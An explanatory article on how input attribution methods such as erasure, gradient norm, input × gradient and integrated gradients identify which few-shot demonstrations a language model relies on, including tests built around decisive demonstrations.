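# Which Demonstrations a Language Model Relies On: Attribution Methods for Few-Shot Prompts

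## What does it mean for a language model to rely on a demonstration?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. One common way to put such a model to work is to show it solved examples. The user writes a few inputs with their outputs, adds one input without an output, and lets the model continue. The whole text is a few-shot prompt. Each solved example in it is a demonstration, and the unsolved input at the end is the target question. A very short prompt could look like this:

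```
The film was wonderful → A
The book was tedious → B
The book was wonderful → A
The film was tedious →
```

Two rules fit the first two lines. The letter may depend on the sentence's tone (praise or complaint) or on its subject (film or book). In the third line, a book has the letter that a film had before, so only the tone rule still fits, and the answer to the target question is B.

A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and the model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The network's layers transform these embeddings into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. Let X = [x₁, …, xₙ] be the embeddings of the prompt and q(y | X) the probability that the next token is y. The model answers B when q(B | X) is higher than the probability of any other token.

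The network's weights, which training has set, stay the same throughout. Performing a task from demonstrations in this way is called in-context learning, which Brown and colleagues described for GPT-3 in 2020. Researchers disagree about how much learning it involves. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents it as an efficient way to activate knowledge from pre-training, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. On that view, the demonstrations mostly activate a skill the model already has, and no single demonstration has to matter much.

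### From scoring words to scoring demonstrations

An input attribution method gives every token in the prompt a score, S(xⱼ), for its contribution to the answer. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, tested several such methods on few-shot prompts. For most of them, they obtained the score of a whole demonstration eₖ by adding up the scores of its tokens:

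S(eₖ) = Σ S(xⱼ), over all tokens xⱼ in eₖ.

The demonstration with the highest total is the one that the method picks out.

Researchers had mostly tried these methods on single inputs. If a classifier reads "The film was tedious" and returns a negative label, a high score on "tedious" links that word to the label of the sentence containing it. A demonstration helps define the task but is not part of the sentence being classified. As Ye and colleagues point out, scoring demonstrations therefore means tracing something like learning across several instances, as well as the link between input and output within the target question. The demonstrations are in effect training data placed in the prompt. Asking which of them mattered resembles asking which training example shaped an ordinary classifier. Researchers had studied that problem somewhat separately because training data are normally absent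 from the input when a model makes its prediction.

A single score has to cover both relations, even though they can hold for different demonstrations. In the prompt above, the second line shares the word "tedious" with the target question and contains the letter B. The third line has neither but determines the rule.

### Three senses of reliance

A demonstration can matter as evidence. An ideal reasoner who considered the two candidate rules and gave every line equal weight would find the third line decisive, since the rules tie without it. But "The book was wonderful → A" fits both rules when it stands alone, and it excludes sorting by subject only when compared with one of the other lines. Evidential value depends on the prompt and the candidate rules, not on any particular model.

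Behavioural influence is specific to one model. An experimenter measures it by altering a demonstration and checking whether the model's answer changes. The result depends on the alteration, so the same line can seem irrelevant when it is deleted but crucial when it is relabelled. Deleting the third line leaves two rules that fit equally well, and a model that favours sorting by tone will still answer B. Changing that line's letter from A to B makes sorting by subject the only rule that fits, and a model that follows its demonstrations should now switch to A.

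Reliance can also mean internal use, that is, which demonstration the model's computation draws on. A model might match "tedious" with "tedious" and copy the B from the second line without comparing the third line with anything. Its answer would be the same as the ideal reasoner's. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that label political texts follow written definitions, and cautions that its outcome categories record which rule a prediction agrees with but not which information produced it.

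Experiments show that a demonstration's influence on a model's behaviour can differ from its evidential value. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave small models prompts with eight demonstrations that all carried one label, and then asked about an item of the opposite class. Accuracy fell to 12% or less in all six models. One corrective demonstration placed directly before the target question raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. The same demonstration had no effect in first place, although its evidential value was the same. The case is extreme, but Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, also found that models make more use of information close to the target question.

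Internal use raises a further difficulty because a part of the computation can be enough to produce an effect without being necessary for it. Liu ran Pythia-1B on a prompt whose demonstrations all had the same label, and replaced the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, with their outputs from a run with balanced labels. Replacing the outputs of four of the model's 128 heads closed 87.6% of the gap in the probability of the right answer. Yet when Liu switched off the heads that a separate analysis had identified as promoting the wrong label, the error remained. Liu attributes this to redundant pathways. Similarly, if two demonstrations each suffice to convey a rule, removing only one of them changes nothing.

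### Faithful and plausible explanations

An attribution is an explanation of a model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible when it convinces people and faithful when it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. They describe an imaginary method that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People using this method would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights go together with correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model arrived at its output.

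For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against testing faithfulness by agreement with human-supplied answers, which reflect what a model ought to use. This confusion can arise with few-shot prompts. Any reader can see that the third of the four lines above settles the rule, so an attribution that selects it looks right, but the attribution is faithful only if the model's answer came from that line. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that an explanation can be plausible and even objectively correct, but still unfaithful, when the model reached the same conclusion in another way.

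Jacovi and Goldberg also examine an assumption behind a common test, which deletes the highest-scoring parts of an input and observes how the output changes. The test assumes that each part contributes independently of the others. They do not endorse this assumption, and a demonstration that is informative only alongside another one violates it. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that a method may be faithful enough for some tasks or inputs but not for others. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds that a check is useful only if it could also refute the explanation.

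### Why ordinary tasks give no answer key

Testing an attribution method requires prompts for which the correct attribution is known. Ordinary tasks rarely provide them, as Ye and colleagues explain. For example, sixteen correctly labelled film reviews all illustrate the same rule, so any of them could replace any other. The model may also need none of them. In Krishna Kumar's *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified film reviews from the SST-2 dataset with 90.4% accuracy from an instruction alone and 92.5% with eight demonstrations, so the demonstrations added only about two points. On QQP, where the model must recognise questions that mean the same, accuracy rose from 40.6% to 78.4%. The demonstrations clearly helped there, but the gain does not show which of the eight the model relied on.

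It is unclear whether a demonstration even has to be correct. The best-known evidence comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. The study used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but tested the two largest models on only six of them. It used each model with two methods. The direct method compares how probable each label is given the input, and the channel method compares how probable the input is given each label. Prompts contained either no demonstrations, 16 with correct labels, or 16 with labels drawn at random from the possible ones. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points compared with correct labels, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

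Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the original inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points for the direct method, but by at most 2 for the channel method. Prompts that listed only inputs or only labels performed about as badly as prompts with no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing which labels exist, what kind of text to expect and what format to follow. Any of the 16 demonstrations shows these things about equally well. If demonstrations helped only in these ways, the question of which one the model relied on would often have no answer.

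Later work showed that it is not the whole story. Min and colleagues had themselves reported a gap of nearly 14 points for one model on a dataset of financial sentences. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a direct reply, traced the apparent indifference to labels partly to averaging over datasets. With the model GPT-J, accuracy on one hate-speech dataset differed by as much as 80 points between entirely correct and entirely wrong labels. The reply also fitted a straight line,

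y = β₀ + β₁s,

where y is accuracy and s is the percentage of correct labels. Over 17 classification datasets the slope β₁ was as high as 0.309, so each additional percentage point of wrong labels cost about 0.3 points of accuracy. Single datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The slope tended to be small where the model could hardly do the task at all, which means that indifference to labels is sometimes just failure.

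Kossen and colleagues repeated the random-label test with a finer measure, the log probability the model gives to the correct label, which can change even when the model's top answer doesn't. Where demonstrations helped, random labels almost always lowered this measure, and for the largest model, LLaMa-2-70B, they did so on all nine tasks. They suggest that Min and colleagues saw so little effect because accuracy is a coarse measure, the effect grows with more than 16 demonstrations, most of the earlier models were small, and some may have been close to guessing. They also built a task that no model could have seen in training, which was to tell apart private messages written by two of the paper's authors. The models did better than chance, so they must have learned the link between style and author from the demonstrations.

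Consistently flipped labels give a model a new rule to learn, while random labels obscure the original one. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) therefore treats the two as separate tests, and reports that every model learned the flipped labels on contextual understanding tasks. Other results are mixed. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), flipping all labels cut the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3% to 22.5%, measured against the true labels, so the model mostly followed the new rule. Small models barely changed their answers. Large models also differed. Flan-PaLM, a version of Google's PaLM with extra training on instructions, never fell below chance, while plain PaLM fell as low as 31%. In Krishna Kumar's test, eight flipped demonstrations left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 47.4% on SST-2, close to chance, so its answers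 did not consistently follow either the original labels or the flipped ones. More demonstrations may lead a model to follow the new rule. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model adopted flipped sentiment labels, but needed substantially more demonstrations than it did to take on a persona.

How the user selects the demonstrations also matters. Min and colleagues sampled theirs at random from the training data. Mishra and colleagues instead retrieved the labelled texts most similar to the target question. When they changed only the labels of these texts, the predictions shifted towards the new labels. On the two tasks where retrieval helped substantially, a plain vote among the labels of the retrieved texts, without a language model, recovered 74–93% of the improvement.

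A researcher who takes a prompt from an ordinary dataset therefore cannot assume that one demonstration was decisive, or that none was. For this reason, Ye and colleagues used artificial tasks and wrote prompts in which exactly one demonstration rules out the competing rule.

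## How do attribution methods score each demonstration?

Ye and colleagues tested four attribution methods: erasure, gradient norm, input × gradient and integrated gradients. All four measure or estimate how the answer's probability, q(y | X), depends on each part of the prompt. Erasure measures the effect of removing a part of the prompt. The gradient norm reflects how much the probability responds to a tiny shift in a token's embedding. Input × gradient and integrated gradients use responses to such tiny shifts to estimate the effect of a large change.

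### Erasure

The erasure score of a token xⱼ is the drop in the answer's probability when that token is missing:

S(xⱼ) = q(y | X) − q(y | X₋ⱼ),

where X₋ⱼ is the prompt without xⱼ. A positive score means that the token supported the answer, and a negative score means that the model would have been more confident without it. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), which proposed the approach, makes use of both signs. Harmful removals show which parts a decision needs, and helpful removals show where a model relies on something it should ignore.

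Deleting a token from the text moves every later token forward by one position, which could itself change the probability. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) instead replaces the token's embedding with zeros. Ye's team did the same in their earlier Japanese-language study, *文脈内学習における文脈内事例の寄与度推定* (葉, 栗林 and colleagues, 2024). Zeroing keeps the positions intact but leaves an empty token in the prompt, which the other tokens can still attend to.

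In their later study, Ye and colleagues instead blocked attention, which moves information between positions. They set attention to the erased token to zero in every layer, so the remaining tokens kept their original positions but received no information from it. Blocking attention in only one layer would not be enough, because the information could still travel through the others.

One attribution method scores a demonstration by erasing its whole input and output at once and measuring the effect. Erasing single tokens would leave incomplete demonstrations in the prompt, such as an input without its output, and the separate effects might not add up to the effect of removing the whole demonstration. The method follows the leave-one-out idea that influence functions apply to training data.

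One general objection to erasure is that the altered input may be unnatural. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that, for images, a network's score can drop simply because its training data contained nothing like the altered image. This objection is weaker for whole demonstrations, since a prompt with nine examples instead of ten is still an ordinary prompt, apart from the gap in its position numbers.

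### Gradient norm

The gradient of the answer's probability with respect to a token's embedding is a list of slopes, one for each number in the embedding:

g(xⱼ) = ∇ₓⱼ q(y | X).

Each slope gives the rate at which the probability changes when that number changes slightly. The gradient norm turns the list into a single score by adding up the absolute values, which is called the L1 norm:

S(xⱼ) = ‖g(xⱼ)‖₁.

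If each number in the embedding changes by at most a tiny amount ε, the probability changes by at most about ε times this score. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for the Euclidean norm, which gives the largest effect that a small shift of fixed length can have in any direction.

A user could not make these shifts by editing the prompt, because an embedding that has moved slightly away from "tedious" is usually not the embedding of any other word. The score also uses absolute values, so a demonstration that pushes the model towards its answer gets the same score as one that pushes equally hard against it. Yin and Neubig left the gradient norm out of their experiment with human users partly for this reason.

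A more serious problem arises where the probability has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a gradient-based score is also zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, when a language model is almost certain of its answer, the probability is close to 1 and small changes to the prompt barely affect it.

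### Input × gradient and integrated gradients

Input × gradient takes the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which means multiplying each slope by the corresponding number in the embedding and adding up the results:

S(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ) · xⱼ.

The dot product estimates how much erasing the embedding with zeros would lower the probability. The estimate would be exact if the slopes stayed the same from the actual embedding down to zero. The score can be positive or negative, and it depends on the embedding's length as well as the slopes.

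Since the slopes usually change along the way, integrated gradients measure them at many points. The procedure begins with a baseline prompt X′ that stands for the absence of information. Ye and colleagues used a sequence of zero vectors, one for each token. It then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real prompt, computes the gradient at points along the line, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

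S(xⱼ) = (xⱼ − xⱼ′) · ∫₀¹ ∇ₓⱼ q(y | X′ + α(X − X′)) dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real prompt. In practice, a sum over a finite number of steps approximates the integral. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), notes that input × gradient is the version with a single step and a baseline of zeros.

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients so that the scores of all tokens add up to q(y | X) − q(y | X′), a property they call completeness. To see why this holds, let h(α) be the probability at point α on the line. By the chain rule, the slope of h is the sum over all tokens of the gradient times (xⱼ − xⱼ′). The integral of this slope from 0 to 1 is the sum of the scores, and it also equals h(1) − h(0), which is q(y | X) − q(y | X′). In the flat example above, x therefore receives a score of 1, the full change in the output.

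Even when completeness holds, the line may not pass through sensible prompts. Halfway along it, every embedding, including those of the target question, has half its normal length, and Ye and colleagues suspect that such a prompt no longer presents the same task.

### The four methods on one small example

Suppose a prompt has two demonstrations, each represented by a single number, a = 0.5 and b = 3. Let the probability of the right answer be σ(4a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The baseline for both a and b is zero.

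With these values, 4a + b = 5, so the probability is σ(5) = 0.993. The slope of σ at 5 is σ(5) × (1 − σ(5)) = 0.0066. The four methods score each demonstration as follows.

- **Gradient norm.** The slope for a is 4 × 0.0066 = 0.027, and the slope for b is 0.007.
- **Input × gradient.** Multiplying each slope by its input gives 0.5 × 0.027 = 0.013 for a and 3 × 0.0066 = 0.020 for b.
- **Integrated gradients.** Between the baseline and the real input, the probability rises from σ(0) = 0.5 to 0.993, a total of 0.493. Along the straight line, a and b contribute to the sum 4a + b in the constant ratio of 2 to 3, so a receives two fifths of the total and b three fifths.
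- **Erasure.** Without a the probability is σ(3) = 0.953, a drop of 0.041. Without b it is σ(2) = 0.881, a drop of 0.113.

| Method | Score of a | Score of b | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.027 | 0.007 | a |
| Input × gradient | 0.013 | 0.020 | b |
| Integrated gradients | 0.197 | 0.296 | b |
| Erasure | 0.041 | 0.113 | b |

The gradient norm ranks a first because the model multiplies a by four, so a small change in a has four times the effect of an equal change in b. The other methods rank b first because b is much further from zero and adds 3 to the sum, while a adds only 2.

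The scores also differ greatly in size. The two erasure scores add up to 0.153, although removing both demonstrations would lower the probability by 0.493. When only one is removed, the other keeps the probability at 0.88 or higher. Input × gradient gives even smaller values because it uses the slope at the real input, where the curve is almost flat. The slope at the baseline is 0.25, about 38 times the slope at the real input.

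Even without this flatness, the gradient norm would rank the two demonstrations in the opposite order from the other three methods. If the methods explained the sum 4a + b instead of the probability, the gradient norm would give 4 and 1, while each of the other three would give 2 and 3. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that input × gradient agrees with the other methods it analyses whenever the model is linear.

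### Sensitivity and contribution

The same work distinguishes local attribution, which describes how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, from global attribution, which describes a feature's effect compared with a baseline. Plainer names for these are sensitivity and contribution. The gradient norm measures sensitivity, and the other three methods measure or estimate contribution. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing the two kinds separately, since a sensitivity score must be multiplied by the input before it can be interpreted as a change in the output.

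*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no single set of scores can serve both purposes if it assigns one number to each input. The linear sum above helps explain why. Its slopes are 4 and 1 for any a and b, but the total to be divided between a and b changes with their values.

Erasure comes closest to measuring behavioural influence, but only for complete removal. None of the four methods measures the effect of relabelling a demonstration.

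Methods that measure contribution can disagree when demonstrations work together. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. The output is 1, and integrated gradients assigns all of it to x₁, the smaller value, which limits the output along the whole path from the baseline. Erasure gives each input a score of 1, because setting either one to zero lowers the output to 0. Shapley values, which average over the orders in which the inputs could be added, give each input one half. The same problem arises when a decisive demonstration excludes a rule only in combination with an ambiguous one, because there is more than one reasonable way to divide the credit.

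Such disagreements are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They argue that a disagreement is evidence about the model only if the methods share the same baseline, path and way of removing features. On this view, if the gradient norm and erasure select different demonstrations, that alone is not evidence that either method has described the model incorrectly.

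### Explaining one answer against another

A demonstration can raise an answer's probability for reasons unrelated to the rule, for example by showing that the output should be a single capital letter. Yin and Neubig addressed this problem in ordinary text. Given "Can you stop the dog from", the language model GPT-2 continues with "barking", and standard methods often give the highest score to "from", the word just before the prediction. That word helps explain why a verb ending in "-ing" follows, but not why the verb is "barking".

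They therefore explained the prediction against a foil, an alternative that the model could have produced. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" stood out, and with "walking" as the foil, "stop" did. To obtain such contrastive scores, they replaced the probability of the answer with the difference between the probabilities of the answer and the foil, y_f. Ye and colleagues adopted three of their formulas:

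- **Contrastive erasure:** S\*(xⱼ) = [q(y | X) − q(y | X₋ⱼ)] − [q(y_f | X) − q(y_f | X₋ⱼ)]
- **Contrastive gradient norm:** S\*(xⱼ) = ‖g\*(xⱼ)‖₁
- **Contrastive input × gradient:** S\*(xⱼ) = g\*(xⱼ) · xⱼ

where g\*(xⱼ) = ∇ₓⱼ [q(y | X) − q(y_f | X)]. For erasure and input × gradient, the contrastive score is the ordinary score for the answer minus the ordinary score for the foil. This is not true of the gradient norm, which subtracts the gradients first and takes the absolute values afterwards. If a shift raises the answer's probability and lowers the foil's by the same amount, the two gradients have equal norms, and subtracting one norm from the other would give zero. The contrastive gradient norm is instead twice the ordinary one.

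In the tests by Ye and colleagues, the foil is the answer that the competing rule would give. If sorting by tone gives B and sorting by subject gives A, the foil is A. They report their main results with the contrastive versions of these three methods and the ordinary version of integrated gradients.

Including a foil can change which demonstration ranks highest. In an invented example, a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 and the foil 0.05. Removing demonstration A lowers the right answer to 0.60 but raises the foil only to 0.10, because most of the lost probability goes to outputs in the wrong format. Removing demonstration B lowers the right answer to 0.65 and raises the foil to 0.30. Ordinary erasure measures the drop in the right answer's probability, so it ranks A higher (0.30 against 0.25). Contrastive erasure measures the drop in the right answer's lead over the foil,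 so it ranks B higher (0.50 against 0.35), since removing B moves the model towards the competing rule.

Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on pairs of English sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" requires the plural pronoun. Overall, contrastive scores identified the words that determine the grammar better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the relevant word and the prediction. This is encouraging for few-shot prompts, where a decisive demonstration can be far from the target question. However, the test compared scores with the words a grammarian would choose, so it measured agreement with human expectations rather than faithfulness.

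How much a foil helps also depends on the task. If only two outputs have appreciable probability, the foil's probability is one minus the answer's, so every contrastive score is double the ordinary score and the ranking of demonstrations stays the same. Using a foil matters more when researchers explain logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, because the answer's logit can rise without the foil's falling.

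葉 and colleagues used logits in their earlier study, where adding the foil made the gradient norm much less accurate. The ordinary gradient norm selected the right one of three demonstrations in more than 80% of prompts. With Llama 2 13B, the contrastive version selected the first demonstration in every prompt, regardless of where the decisive one was.

Liu and colleagues propose a score for a token's influence on the whole probability distribution, for cases such as translation where many continuations are acceptable. On two benchmarks that remove tokens from the input, this score and a related one for the model's confidence beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. For a prompt with two candidate rules, though, using a foil more directly addresses why the model followed one rule and not the other.

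### From token scores to demonstration scores

The gradient-based methods score a demonstration by adding up its token scores. With the gradient norm, this sum is the L1 norm of the gradient for the whole demonstration, because the L1 norm is a sum of absolute values. With input × gradient, the sum estimates the effect of setting all the demonstration's embeddings to zero together. With integrated gradients, it is the demonstration's share of the total difference in output between the prompt and the baseline, some of which goes to the tokens of the target question.

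A sum of gradient norms favours long demonstrations because every token adds to it. For example, eight tokens with norms of 0.02 each total 0.16, while four tokens with norms of 0.03 each total only 0.12. 葉 and colleagues avoided this bias by making all demonstrations equally long. They also excluded the marker that the tokenizer places at the start of the text.

Methods with signed scores have the opposite problem, since positive and negative values can cancel out. If a demonstration's three tokens score 0.30, −0.25 and −0.03, its total is 0.02, which is less than the 0.05 of a demonstration whose tokens score 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. A low total can therefore mean either that nothing in the demonstration affected the answer or that its parts had strong effects in opposite directions.

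Ranking demonstrations by their signed totals can put one with a score of −0.40 last, even if it affected the probability more than any other. This is reasonable when the aim is to find what supported the answer, but it makes comparisons with the gradient norm harder, because that method can rank a demonstration first for making the answer less likely.

Ye and colleagues tried two alternatives to the sum. One gives each demonstration the score of its highest-scoring token, so 0.30 would beat 0.02 in the example above. This removes cancellation and the direct effect of length, but makes the demonstration's score depend on a single token. The other averages the embeddings of all tokens in a demonstration and scores the resulting vector, which they call a coalition embedding. The maximum produced the same overall pattern as the sum. Averaging the embeddings also made little difference, except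 for input × gradient on a task where the rule could be either the presence of an adjective or title case. Their general findings therefore do not seem to depend on how they combined the token scores, although the choice could still change which demonstration ranks first in a particular prompt.

### Computing cost

A forward pass runs a prompt through the model to obtain the probabilities. A single backward pass then works back through the layers to compute the gradients for every token in the prompt. The gradient norm and input × gradient therefore need one forward pass and one backward pass, however many demonstrations there are.

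Erasure requires one forward pass with the full prompt and one more for each demonstration removed. Integrated gradients requires a forward and a backward pass at each step along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues give a range of 20 to 300 steps.

| Method | Passes with 10 demonstrations | Passes with 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure of whole demonstrations | 11 forward | 101 forward |
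| Gradient norm | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Input × gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | 20–300 forward, 20–300 backward | 20–300 forward, 20–300 backward |

Every method is slower on longer prompts because each pass takes longer. Adding a foil takes almost no extra compute, because one forward pass gives the probabilities of both answers and one backward pass gives the gradient of their difference.

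Erasure takes a lot of computation for long prompts, and even more if a researcher erases single tokens or combinations of demonstrations. Gradient methods need backward passes, which require access to the model's weights and a great deal of computing power. Ye and colleagues cite this as one reason they could not include very large models such as Llama-2-70B. With ten demonstrations per prompt, their evaluation took around 10 hours for the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B and about 24 hours for Gemma-2-27B. The whole study, including training and exploratory runs, used about 700 GPU hours.

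### Attention weights and edit distance

Ye and colleagues also included simpler baselines, such as random choice, attention weights, edit distance, and the model's own report of which demonstration helped it.

In every layer, the model computes attention weights that determine how much each position draws from the positions before it. The attention baseline adds these weights up across tokens and uses the totals as scores, which requires only a forward pass. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) acknowledge that the weights are easy to extract and conveniently provide one number per token, but they see no compelling reason to use attention to find the most relevant tokens, since input attribution methods suit that purpose better.

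An attention weight shows how much one position draws from another, but not whether that information affects the answer. Sarpong and Commey describe a related criticism, that different attention patterns can produce nearly identical predictions. Ye and colleagues note that researchers generally consider attention weights unreliable as explanations, and included the weights to see whether attribution methods do better.

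Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another, and it does not involve the model's computation. Ye and colleagues joined the target question to its answer and each demonstration's input to its output, then selected the demonstration with the smallest edit distance from the target. If this baseline often found the decisive demonstration, an attribution method could succeed on the same prompts merely by favouring similar text.

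For the target question "The film was tedious" with the answer B, the closest demonstration is "The book was tedious → B", which differs only in the four letters of "book". The demonstration that determines the rule, "The book was wonderful → A", is much further away because its adjective and label also differ.

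## How can a test be built in which the right demonstration is known?

To create prompts whose decisive demonstration is known, Ye and colleagues extended linguistics experiments in which a learner sees only evidence that fits two rules. Their test also resembles one in which researchers plant a clue in a model's training data.

### Evidence that fits two rules

The linguistic experiments go back to Noam Chomsky's poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. The sentences that children hear fit more than one possible grammar, yet children settle on the same one, so Chomsky concluded that something besides the evidence must guide them. An experimenter can put a machine in a similar position by training it on examples that fit two rules, then testing it on a case where the rules give different answers to see which one it follows.

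McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained neural networks to turn English statements into questions or to change the tense of verbs. In both tasks, the training examples fitted both a rule based on grammatical structure and one based on word order. Every feature of network design that they varied affected how the networks generalised, but only a tree-structured design favoured the grammatical rule in both tasks. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) found a similar preference for linguistic rules in RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, but only after a great deal of pre-training.

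Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) moved the experiment into the prompt in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*. They gave models up to eight demonstrations of question formation, such as "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn", which becomes a question when "have" moves to the front. The sentence has only one auxiliary verb, so it fits both a rule that moves the main auxiliary and a rule that moves the first one. The rules give different results for "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", where the correct question begins with "Haven't" but moving the first auxiliary gives "Have".

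Let s(x) = 1 if the syntactic rule gives the right output for sentence x, and p(x) = 1 if the positional rule does. Mueller and colleagues used three sets of sentences:

- **Demonstrations:** s(x) = 1 and p(x) = 1
- **Control questions:** s(x) = 1 and p(x) = 1
- **Critical questions:** s(x) = 1 and p(x) = 0

A model that follows only the positional rule scores 100% on the control questions and 0% on the critical ones. Without the control questions, a low score on the critical ones could mean that the model had not learned the task at all.

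Of the ten models, all except GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did well on the control questions, but their scores on the critical questions varied widely. Model size did not explain the differences. CodeLlama, with 34 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at question formation, which Mueller and colleagues attribute to its additional training on computer code. They also found that models relied on shortcuts when asked whether one sentence follows from another. PaLM answered 98% of items correctly when a superficial comparison of the sentences gave the right answer, but 60% when it gave the wrong one.

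These experiments measure a model's default rule, so they have no known right demonstration against which to check an attribution method. Every demonstration fits both rules, so none is evidence for one over the other. The model's answer to the critical question shows the experimenter which rule it used, but the question contains no evidence about which rule is correct.

### A clue planted in the training data

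Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial clues to datasets of film reviews and Wikipedia comments so that they would know which tokens determined the label. They invented two tokens, #0 and #1, and inserted them into copies of existing texts. In the simplest version, the token alone determines the label. In another, it does so only if another special token is also present. In a third, both #0 and #1 appear, and whichever comes first determines the label. The new texts made each dataset 20% larger.

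A model may not use the clue even when its location is known, so Bastings and colleagues ran two checks. Models trained with the artificial texts scored at least 99.7% on new texts whose labels depended on the clue. Models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, which is chance. Together, these results show that the first group of models had learned the clue and that nothing else in the texts revealed the label.

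They then measured precision, the share of clue tokens among a method's highest-scoring tokens, counting the top token for a single-token clue and the top two for a pair. In an LSTM, an older type of neural network, input × gradient found the single token every time. When a token was a clue only if another token was also present, precision on long film reviews fell to 0.35. A method that finds a simple clue may therefore miss one that depends on two parts of the input.

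Such a clue is always in the text that the model is classifying. In a few-shot prompt, the evidence for the rule is in the demonstrations, not in the example the model has to answer, and it may emerge only when the model compares several examples.

### One decisive demonstration among ambiguous ones

Ye and colleagues kept the ambiguous prompt of Mueller and colleagues but added one demonstration for which the two rules give different outputs. They also replaced natural grammar with artificial tasks, because a model's existing knowledge of English could interfere with what it learns from the prompt. In their templates, the output of the added demonstration is the only part of the prompt that changes with the correct rule. A model that reliably answers correctly under both rules must therefore be using that output.

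In ADD-OR-MULTIPLY, the output repeats the letter in the input, and the model has to work out how many times:

```
aa → aaaa
hh → hhhh
vvv → vvvvv
i →
```

The candidate rules are to add two letters or to double their number.

- **Line 1** turns two letters into four. Since 2 + 2 = 2 × 2, both rules fit.
- **Line 2** does the same with another letter. It rules out the possibility that the pattern is specific to the letter a, but not either candidate.
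- **Line 3** turns three letters into five. Doubling would have given six, so only adding two still fits.

The answer is therefore iii. If the third line had ended in six letters instead, it would have ruled out adding two, and the answer would be ii.

Adding m letters and multiplying the length by n give the same result for an input of length L only if L + m = nL, so L = m / (n − 1). In this prompt m = n = 2, so every ambiguous demonstration must have two letters on the left and four on the right, and the decisive one stands out by its length. It is also the longest, which could help the gradient norm identify it when the method adds up token scores, but not when it takes only the highest one.

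VERB-OBJECT uses the verbs "like" and "love" with the names of cities and animals. With example words filled in, a prompt could be:

```
like Paris → True
love dogs → False
like cats → True
love Rome →
```

One candidate rule gives True for "like", and the other gives True for a city. A model that does not yet know which way round the labels go must also consider the reverse of each:

| Demonstration | "like" is True | "love" is True | City is True | Animal is True |
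|---|---|---|---|---|
| like Paris → True | fits | ruled out | fits | ruled out |
| love dogs → False | fits | ruled out | fits | ruled out |
| like cats → True | fits | ruled out | ruled out | fits |

Each line on its own fits two rules. The first two lines fit the same two, so repeating them can't show which rule is right. Combining the third line with either of the others leaves only the rule that "like" is True, so the answer for "love Rome" is False. If "like cats" had the output False, the same comparison would leave only the rule about cities, and the answer would be True.

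Even then, the answer follows only if the rule depends on a single feature. "True if the line contains 'like' or a city" also fits the three demonstrations, but it gives True for "love Rome". The demonstrations never pair "love" with a city, so they don't rule out this compound rule. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that models might interpret the tasks in unintended ways. They consider this a minor problem because they only needed the models to treat two answers as possible and use the decisive demonstration to choose between them.

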